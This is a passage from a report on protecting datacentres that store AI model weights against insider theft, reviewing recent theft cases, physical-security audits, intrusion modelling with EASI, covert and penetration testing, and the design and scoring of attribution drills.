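OpenAI recovered no files from the recorder's encrypted memory card. The best evidence that somebody had recorded the company's meetings came later, from Alfozan's computer. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes a filing of 23 November in which prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files. Dozens were recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September. Alfozan had apparently sorted the files by date, renamed them according to their content and uploaded at least some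 to Dropbox.

If the recorder behind the television arrived on 28 September, the recordings from earlier in the month must have come from another device or an earlier hiding place. Their source could matter at trial, because US federal law generally lets people record conversations they take part in. Calendars and door records could help show whether he was in a particular meeting. The charge also covers attempts, so prosecutors may not need a recording from the conference room.

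Prosecutors have been less consistent about whether this was espionage. In October they called Alfozan a danger to national security and said he had often exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family who was encouraging him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that Tse was troubled by the Saudi consulate's offer to pay the whole bond, which would have left Alfozan with little to lose by fleeing.

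In November, prosecutors said they knew of no evidence of espionage, trade secret theft or work for a foreign government on his part. Days later, in their 23 November filing, they argued that he had probably captured trade secrets. On 24 November Tse released him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. According to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*, Tse said there was "no spy story" before the court. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said there were 540 recordings and that investigators had found trade secret material on Alfozan's computer.

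The recordings concern what Alfozan did, and the messages might suggest why, but neither shows that a government asked him to do it. His lawyers deny that he has any special ties to the Saudi government. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

Electronic devices found in a suspect's home may have ordinary household uses. At the October bail hearing, prosecutors drew attention to several devices in Alfozan's home, and his lawyers replied that they monitored heat, water use and the family cat's litter box.

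### A customs supervisor and the swapped parts

The other 2026 case is closer to a datacentre technician's work. Tom's Hardware, citing a report in The Maine Wire, describes charges against Terry Liu, a supervisor at US Customs and Border Protection in Maine. Liu allegedly took parts from at least 46 government computers at three border facilities and replaced them with cheaper ones. Investigators counted 39 computers with changed processors, eight with changed hard drives and six with changed memory.

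Liu provided IT support but had no permission to alter the machines. The port director had ordered Liu in writing not to move computers or their parts, which made it harder to explain the footage as routine work.

Hidden cameras recorded Liu opening computers during the midnight shift. One recording shows Liu scraping old paste off a processor and fitting a replacement, and another shows a memory module going into Liu's desk drawer. Records from the retailer Newegg showed 16 trade-ins of matching processors between May 2025 and July 2026, for about $200 each. Liu had also sent shipping labels and receipts between a personal email address and a government one. In an interview, Liu reportedly admitted to the swaps and first claimed the swaps were meant to make the computers faster.

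The swaps seem to have gone on for more than a year, while every computer stayed on its desk. Counting the machines, or even the drives inside them, would have shown nothing missing, but an inventory by serial number could have exposed the swapped drives.

The trade-in records and the footage also support each other. Thousands of people could have sold the same model of processor, and the cameras recorded only some of the swaps, but the two sources together show a person removing parts and then selling parts of the same kind.

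### Which record decided each case

| Case | Evidence that pointed most strongly to a person | Main gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | None made public | Who took the drives out | No charges |
| Vault 7 | Traces on Schulte's workstation; the time somebody last opened the backup | Deleted logs; how the files left | Partial deadlock, then conviction and 40 years |
| Google | Files in Ding's personal cloud account | Badge scans that were false until footage exposed them | Convicted on 14 counts |
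| OpenAI | Camera added to the room; prompts about the device; recordings on Alfozan's computer | Footage of the installation | Not-guilty plea; trial due in January 2027 |
| Customs | Hidden cameras; trade-in records | Checks that could have exposed the swaps earlier | Charged; reported confession |

Badge logs decided none of these cases. The log at Google was wrong, and at Los Alamos the record investigators most needed did not exist. Schulte and Alfozan worked for the organisations they were accused of betraying, so showing that they were on the premises would have proved little. Badge logs can still shorten a list of suspects, even if they are not the main evidence at trial.

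Cameras installed in response to a specific suspicion were the most useful. Those at OpenAI and the border facilities covered a particular place, and investigators already knew what behaviour to look for. Ordinary surveillance footage at Google was valuable for a narrower purpose, showing that a badge and its owner were in different countries.

Much of the best evidence was material the suspects had kept. Ding had the files in his own account, Alfozan allegedly had an orderly archive of recordings, and Liu had receipts. A thief who handed a drive of model weights to a buyer on the way home would leave much less evidence, so investigators would depend more on the building's records.

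The comparison is also biased, because solved cases are far more likely to become public than unsolved ones. Suppose 100 insiders steal something, half of them once and half repeatedly, and investigators identify 10 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second. Of the 35 solved cases, 30 would involve repeated theft. Anyone who studied only those 35 would conclude that about 86 percent of thieves steal repeatedly, when the true figure is 50 percent, and would overestimate how useful it is to install cameras after the first loss.

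The Los Alamos case is an exception among the public cases because nobody was identified. It was discovered because two physical objects were missing from a vault, whereas copying files leaves the originals in place. The CIA learned of the Vault 7 theft because the stolen files appeared on the internet, and its task force conceded that the agency might still not have known if a foreign state had received the files and kept quiet.

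## Testing whether the controls work

A CIA task force examined the agency's poor server logs only after WikiLeaks had begun publishing the stolen files. A datacentre can look for similar weaknesses before a theft, and the table compares four ways of doing so.

| Test | What happens | What a pass shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document audit | An assessor reads policies, plans and sample records | The site has the required rules and paperwork | Staff ignore the rules, or equipment is broken |
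| Acceptance test | The buyer watches the contractor demonstrate doors, cameras and alarms | The equipment met the contract that day | Later faults; how guards behave in an ordinary week |
| Covert entry test | Authorised testers try to get in without the guards' knowledge | The site stopped those people using those methods | Other methods; anyone who is allowed in |
| Attribution drill | Volunteers stage a theft and investigators try to name them | The records were good enough to identify people in those conditions | Thieves who behave differently from volunteers |

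In the invented case, Maria Koller's site could pass an audit, an acceptance test and a covert entry test and still be unable to show whether she used her own card. Koller is allowed into the hall, so none of those tests reproduces what she may have done.

### Audits and accreditation

Assessors who check a site against NIST's catalogue of controls usually follow a companion document, SP 800-53A. The online notes *800-53a* list its three methods as examine, interview and test. For PE-3, the control on entry, an assessor might examine the door policy and a month of logs, and interview a guard about what happens when a card fails. The assessor might also test a door by presenting a cancelled card, which is the only one of these checks that can show whether the card still opens it.

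Checklists based on the guide differ in how much testing they include. AT&T's *Apx M12 Physical and Environmental Protection High Impact* (2018), written for an older edition of the catalogue, includes a step to check that keys, locks and card readers work. For the control that requires a physical security policy, O'Reilly's *Security Controls Evaluation, Testing, and Assessment Handbook* lists only documents to examine and people to interview. That is reasonable for a policy, but an assessor who used only documents and interviews to check doors would learn little about them.

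Pillitteri, who works at NIST, says organisations can customise the SP 800-53A procedures to suit the level of risk they accept. NIST's *SP 800-171Ar3*, the assessment guide for the standard that RAND's SL3 incorporates, likewise lets the customer choose the depth and coverage of an assessment. Two sites could therefore pass the same assessment even if one assessor tried a single door and the other tried all 80. A customer should ask for the assessment plan as well as the result.

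Accreditation under ICD 705, in which a government official approves a SCIF, is a stricter check of the building. The approval is good evidence that the walls, doors and alarm sensors met the rules at the time, but an electrician who drills a new cable hole a month later can leave a wall that no longer complies. Accreditation also doesn't test whether the cameras can identify anyone. Since the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lets a company accredit itself, a cautious company would have an outsider repeat the most important tests.

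### Testing cameras, doors and alarms

Testers run acceptance tests when the contractor hands over the building, but the site can repeat most of them every few months. To test the cameras, testers carry a standard target through each camera's view. The target could be a flat figure 1.6 metres tall with a photograph of a face and a panel of known width. If the contract calls for 500 pixels per metre at the door, a 50-centimetre-wide panel there should span 250 pixels in the image.

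Testers should measure this on archived footage, because a live picture does not show the damage done by compression. They should repeat the test at night and have a person walk the route at normal speed to check for motion blur. At three minutes per view, testing 200 cameras by day and by night takes 20 hours.

Each door needs several short tests:

- A tester opens it with a mechanical key and no card, which should trigger a forced-door alarm.
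- A tester holds it open beyond the permitted time.
- A tester presents a card that the site cancelled an hour earlier.
- Two testers try to pass through on one card.
- A tester leaves, and the log should record the departure.

A test passes only if the alarm sounds at the guards' desk, the log records the right kind of event, and the camera has footage of it with a matching timestamp. If the alarm sounds but the log records nothing, the guards can respond at the time, but an investigator ten weeks later will not know that anything happened.

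To time the response to an alarm, testers should start the clock when the door opens and stop it when a guard reaches the door, not when someone at the desk acknowledges the alarm. Response times vary between drills. If five drills on different shifts take 190, 240, 290, 350 and 430 seconds, the mean is 300 seconds and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results vary, is about 94 seconds. A site that held only one drill, on a quiet afternoon, might have recorded 190 seconds and wrongly taken that as its typical response time.

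To test the archive, testers should ask for footage from a moment on the oldest day the site is supposed to keep. They should check every camera, because a small sample can miss the faulty ones. If 10 of the 200 cameras have lost their old recordings, a random check of 10 cameras has a 59 percent chance of missing all the faulty ones. Software can check whether files exist for all 200, and a person can then play a sample to make sure they open and show the right place.

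### How EASI models an intruder

Response times are more useful when the site knows how long an intruder would need. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) introduced a method, Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, that uses both times to calculate the probability that guards reach an intruder before the intruder finishes. A security manager could do the calculation on a programmable calculator.

Sasser (1978), in *Users Guide for EASI Graphics*, sets out the mathematics in a guide that Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The intruder's path is a series of tasks, such as crossing a yard or breaking through a door. Each task has an average duration and a standard deviation, and may have a sensor at its start. For a path with one sensor, the probability of interruption is:

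P(interruption) = P(detection) × P(communication) × P(arrival in time)

Communication means that the alarm reaches the responders. They arrive in time if their response takes less time than the intruder still needs. EASI assumes that the two times are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), so the difference between them does too.

Suppose a sensor detects an intruder 90 percent of the time, the alarm reaches the guards 95 percent of the time, and the intruder needs another 480 seconds on average. The guards take 300 seconds on average, and both times have a standard deviation of 30 percent, which is 144 seconds for the intruder and 90 for the guards. On average, the guards arrive with 180 seconds to spare. The standard deviation of that margin is:

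√(144² + 90²) ≈ 170 seconds

The average margin is therefore 1.06 standard deviations above zero, and a bell curve gives an 85.5 percent chance that the guards arrive in time. The probability of interruption is:

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.855 ≈ 0.73

If the guards need 900 seconds, they arrive 420 seconds late on average. The standard deviation of the margin rises to 306 seconds, the chance of arriving in time falls to 8.5 percent, and the probability of interruption is about 7 percent. Interruption remains possible because the intruder may be slow and the guards unusually fast.

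Halving the response time to 150 seconds would raise the probability from 73 to about 84 percent. Even guards who arrived instantly could not raise it above 85.5 percent, because they have to receive an alarm first. Raising it further would require better sensors or communications.

The result also depends on how the standard deviation is applied. If the 480 seconds consist of four 120-second tasks, each with a standard deviation of 30 percent, the fast and slow tasks partly cancel out and the total has a standard deviation of only 15 percent. The probability of interruption with a 300-second response is then 80 percent rather than 73. This calculation assumes, as EASI does, that the tasks vary independently, but an intruder with good tools will probably be fast at every door.

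### Why early detection matters

For a path with several sensors, EASI multiplies the chance that each sensor gives the first alarm by the chance that guards can still arrive in time, then adds the results. In Sasser's example, an intruder gets through a fence, passes a camera with a 30 percent chance of detection, breaks through an outer door, walks down a hallway and breaks through an inner door. Sensors on the two doors each detect the intruder 97 percent of the time. Yet the probability of interruption is only 35 percent when guards take four minutes to respond.

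The door sensors work well but go off too late. The intruder needs only another 3.6 minutes to finish after the outer door's sensor goes off, and six seconds after the inner door's. Sasser shows that raising the camera's detection rate to 80 percent would increase the probability to 75 percent, while cutting the response time to three minutes would increase it to almost 90 percent. Delaying the intruder in the hallway for another minute and a half to two minutes would help about as much.

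A training exercise in Sandia National Laboratories' *Path Analysis* (2011) illustrates the same point using the "critical detection point", the last place on the path where an alarm still gives the guards enough time, on average, to interrupt the intruder. Guards who take 146 seconds to respond interrupt the intruder 54 percent of the time. Cutting the response time to 90 seconds raises that to 88 percent, and adding two minutes of delay at the target raises it to 99 percent. Once both changes are in place, adding a vibration sensor to the inner fence makes no visible difference.

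Sensors that trigger too late to stop a theft still help with attribution. If an alarm goes off six seconds before the thief reaches the target, investigators know exactly where in the footage to look for a face.

EASI analyses only the path the user specifies, and an intruder may take a different one. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multipath Very-Simplified Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption v. 2.1* is a later training tool that searches a model of the site for the paths with the lowest probability of interruption. Both tools depend on the detection rates the user enters, so if the 0.9 in the example came from a sales brochure, the 73 percent is no more reliable than the brochure.

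### When an insider triggers no alarm

If Koller walks into the hall with a valid card during her shift, no sensor reacts. EASI gives a task without a sensor a detection probability of zero, so the calculation becomes:

0 × 0.95 × 0.855 = 0

Faster guards and thicker doors make no difference against a technician with authorised access, because the doors open for her and nobody calls the guards. A site can therefore have an excellent EASI score against burglars and a score of zero against its own technicians.

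Sasser's guide allows for insiders who collect material and leave, but their path must include a sensor that can detect them, such as a scanner at the exit. If the scanner detects 60 percent of hidden drives, the alarm reaches a guard 95 percent of the time, and the exit stays shut until the guard arrives, the probability of interruption is about 57 percent. The site could also treat an unscheduled read of a model checkpoint as an alarm, if someone can act on it before the copying ends.

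EASI also assumes that the intruder carries out one continuous sequence of tasks, which gives the guards a deadline. But an insider can spread the steps over several months, as in the keystroke-recorder example, and each visit may look like normal work. Interrupting the theft then depends on someone noticing one of these steps. If nobody does, the company has to rely on attribution.

### What covert tests have found

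Covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, give some idea of how guards perform when they do not expect a test. In early 2024, its investigators tried to enter 14 federal buildings carrying a bag that contained a baton, pepper spray or a multi-purpose tool with a knife. GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025) reports that contract guards found the item in 14 of 27 tests. The Federal Protective Service, which oversees the guards, ran nearly 500 tests of its own between 2020 and 2023, and guards missed prohibited items in about half of them.

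GAO's own sample of 27 tests was small. Even if it had been random, the true detection rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 32 to 71 percent. It was not random, and GAO does not claim that the results apply to other buildings. The larger set of tests makes it less likely that GAO happened to visit 14 unusually bad sites.

Government Executive (2026) describes more recent GAO tests at Department of Veterans Affairs facilities. Investigators got into nonpublic spaces, such as offices, treatment rooms and a blood-draw laboratory, at 8 of 16 facilities. In 26 other tests, an investigator sat in a waiting room drinking from a bottle that appeared to contain alcohol. No employee noticed or responded in 25 of them. Guards were nearby in more than a quarter of the tests.

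Hospitals and public offices are much more open than machine halls, so a good datacentre should be better at keeping strangers out. But the waiting-room test probably has a close equivalent in a datacentre, where technicians who see an unfamiliar person with a laptop and a company vest may assume that somebody else has checked that person.

The federal guards were also checking for weapons being brought in, whereas the greater concern at a datacentre is drives being taken out. A drive is smaller than a baton, and staff carry similar objects for legitimate reasons. Published tests of how often guards detect drives on people leaving a datacentre are hard to find, so each site needs to run its own.

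Force-on-force exercises test the next stage, the guards' response to an attack. A mock attack team tries to reach a target while the guards defend it with simulated weapons. US law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to evaluate nuclear power plants this way at least once every three years. The commission publishes summaries but withholds details of weaknesses because they might help an attacker. Plants know about each exercise in advance, partly so that a separate guard force can keep protecting the site. The results therefore show how guards perform when they are prepared. These exercises are relevant to RAND's armed attackers, but not to a technician who steals a drive during a shift, because the technician never encounters the response force.

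A failed test is most useful if the site finds out why the control failed. GAO recommended that the Federal Protective Service use data from its covert tests to improve guards' performance. A guard who misses a drive may have been tired, badly trained or looking at a poor X-ray image, and each cause needs a different remedy.

### Facility penetration tests

NIST's catalogue covers covert entry under CA-8(3), facility penetration testing. As reproduced in *CA-8 Penetration Testing*, the control calls for attempts to bypass the controls at a building's physical access points. The organisation decides how often to test and whether to announce the tests. An announced test shows whether the doors and sensors can stop someone when everybody is alert, while an unannounced one also shows how the guards normally behave.

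The enhancement is optional, like recorded video. NIST's high baseline omits it, so an operator can meet the baseline without anyone ever having tried to get past its physical controls.

Tests should also check whether the site records an intruder's route. After the testers report how they entered, investigators can compare their account with the logs and footage. If a tester reached the storage racks and left no record, the site has a gap in attribution as well as in access control. If a tester is stopped at the door, the cameras inside go untested, so it may be worth letting some testers continue under escort.

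### The Iowa courthouse arrests

Covert testers do things that look like crimes, so they need permission from people entitled to give it. On 11 September 2019, two employees of the security firm Coalfire, Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn, entered the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel, Iowa, after midnight. An alarm went off and sheriff's officers came. The state's court administration had hired Coalfire to test its security, but the county owned the courthouse and the sheriff guarded it, and nobody had told either of them about the test.

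According to Diaz (2026), in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, six officers confirmed the two men's story and told them they were free to go. Diaz was the testers' lawyer, so this is one side's account. Sheriff Chad Leonard then arrived and had the two men jailed. A court employee telephoned Leonard and asked him to release them, but he did not. They were accused of burglary, a felony with a sentence of up to five years, and of possessing burglary tools.

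Each side could cite parts of the contract in its favour. *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) says that the contract authorised physical tests at five locations. The Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019) confirms that it allowed lockpicking. But tests outside 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. needed the courts' approval, and court officials knew of no request for it. They had expected the testers to pick locks only on rooms that the courts controlled. Coalfire had drafted the contract, and no lawyer for the courts had reviewed it.

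The Associated Press (2019) reported that a law firm hired by the courts concluded that the contract was ambiguous and the supervision poor, but found no deception by either party. The chief justice banned testers from breaking in or entering out of hours, and ordered court staff to consult sheriffs and have a lawyer review every contract.

Prosecutors reduced the burglary charge to trespass and dropped the case in January 2020. De Mercurio and Wynn sued, and in January 2026 the defendants agreed to pay them $600,000. The two testers say the settlement confirms that their work was authorised. However, it ended the lawsuit without a ruling on whether the contract allowed them to be there that night, so other testers can't rely on it as a precedent. *The Courthouse* (2026), an episode of the podcast Darknet Diaries, follows up the story with the two men.

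An AI company that rents space in a datacentre is in much the same position as the Iowa courts. It controls its own cages, but the landlord owns the doors and may employ the guards. The table shows how a written authorisation could avoid each problem.

| Problem in Iowa | What the authorisation should contain |
|---|---|
| The county had not agreed | Signatures from the owner, the operator and the guards' employer |
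| The hours were disputed | Exact dates and times |
| The courts and the testers read the lockpicking clause differently | Permitted methods, and the doors on which testers may use each |
| No lawyer for the courts had read the contract | Legal review by every party that signs |
| A court employee's telephone call did not free the testers | Two contacts with authority over the building, reachable all night |

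Testers should carry a signed copy of their authorization letter, but guards need to confirm it by calling a number they already have, since a thief could forge a letter. Deciding whether to tell the police is harder. According to Diaz, the Iowa test was meant to stay secret from law enforcement so that the results would be valid. But police who respond to an alarm during a test may be armed and expect a burglar. Telling one senior officer beforehand greatly reduces the risk that somebody gets shot, though it slightly increases the risk of a leak.

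The rules should also cover what testers may look at and copy. NIST's text on penetration testing, reproduced in *CA*, warns that testers may see legally protected information. Testers should take only a marked dummy drive out of a hall that holds model weights.

The arrests in Iowa overshadowed the fact that the same men had entered the Polk County Courthouse and the building that houses the Iowa Supreme Court undetected. Only one of the three intrusions was detected.

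### Designing an attribution drill

An attribution drill tests whether investigators could identify the insider behind a theft. Someone outside the security department should organise it. The organiser recruits volunteers among staff and contractors, decides what each will do, and keeps a sealed list of who did what and when. The investigators see the list only after they have handed in their answers.

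The volunteers never touch real weights. One might copy a dummy checkpoint filled with random numbers, and another might take a marked drive from the media store. The organiser then gives the investigators only what they would have in a real case, such as an alert that somebody read the dummy file at 02:14.

The entries should vary in ways that make identification hard. A set of 40 could include 10 in each combination of bright or dim light and a quiet or crowded doorway. Within each group, some volunteers should use their own cards, some should borrow one and some should follow a colleague in. Some should look down or wear a hard hat, as a real thief might. A few volunteers should come from another site, so that the correct answer is sometimes that the person isn't in the staff database.

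The organiser should also include some innocent events, such as a scheduled backup that reads the whole checkpoint, because investigators who know that every case contains a thief will keep looking until they find one.

Some test cases should go to the investigators weeks after the event. If the company expects to take ten weeks to discover a theft, an investigation that starts the next morning does not test whether the site will still have the footage by then, or whether colleagues will remember who was on shift.

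Every drill also involves people who did not volunteer. They appear in the footage, and investigators may wrongly name one of them as the thief. The company should therefore tell staff that it holds drills, without giving dates, and keep the results out of personnel files. It should also decide beforehand what to do if investigators find a real theft.

### Scoring names and time

For each case, investigators either name someone or say they cannot tell, and they state how confident they are. The score should count wrong names separately from cases where investigators name no one, because accusing an innocent colleague is usually worse than leaving a case open. Suppose a right name earns one point, a wrong name loses three points and no name scores zero. The table shows invented results for two teams.

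| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Right names | 30 | 26 |
| Wrong names | 8 | 1 |
| No name | 2 | 13 |
| Score | 6 | 23 |
| Share of accusations that were wrong | 21% | 4% |
| Typical time per case | 5 hours | 9 hours |

Team A identified more of the volunteers and worked faster, but about one in five of its accusations was against the wrong person. Team B did better under this rule because it admitted when the evidence was too weak.

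The penalty also determines how sure a team should be before it names someone. A team that has probability p of being right can expect to score p − 3(1 − p) points, which is positive only if p is above 0.75. A company that wanted to be at least 90 percent sure before it accused anyone would deduct nine points for a wrong name.

Managers can check a team's stated confidence in the same way. If the team says it is 90 percent sure in 20 cases, it should be right in about 18 of them. If it is right in only 12, managers should be sceptical when it says it is 90 percent sure about Koller.

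A test of the controls should record at least two times. The first is how long investigators take to save the footage, which determines whether the evidence survives. The second is how long they take to name someone, because until then a thief can sell the weights or leave the country, and honest colleagues remain under suspicion.

The organiser should also record which link failed in each case. If most misidentifications happen in crowded doorways at night, better lighting or a vestibule will help more than further training.

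### How many trials are enough

A perfect result in a small number of tests is weaker evidence than it seems. If a control fails with probability p each time and the trials are independent, the chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out failure rates that would produce such a perfect result less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is:

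p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

A control that passes 30 trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 10 percent. A sensor that misses 5 percent of tailgaters would have about a one in five chance of catching every tailgater in 30 trials. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 percent takes about 300 trials without a failure.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
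|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even one failure noticeably raises the possible failure rate. With one failure in 30 trials, the true rate could be as high as 15 percent. Fixing the fault and then counting only the other 29 trials would be misleading, so the site should start the trials again after the repair.

The trials also have to cover the conditions that matter. Three hundred daytime entries by one tall employee mostly show how well the control works for that employee, at that door, in daytime. In the drill with 40 entries, each combination of light and crowding has only 10, so even with no failures in the dim, crowded group, a failure rate of up to 26 percent would remain plausible.

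Some controls are easy to test 300 times. Two people testing a tailgating sensor once every two minutes would finish in 10 hours. Full attribution drills take far more work. If each one takes two investigators a working day, 300 would take almost three person-years.

The site can therefore run many trials of each link and a few dozen complete drills. To test the link between a face and a name, it could give investigators 300 door clips, with the names removed, of people whose identity a guard had checked. Other trials could test whether the clocks agree and whether each rack opening has matching footage. Even if each of the six links in the case against Koller passed all 300 of its trials, their remaining failure rates could add up to about 6 percent. The complete drills are still necessary because they can expose problems between the links, such as a video team that takes four days to answer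 a request, by which time the recorder has deleted the footage.
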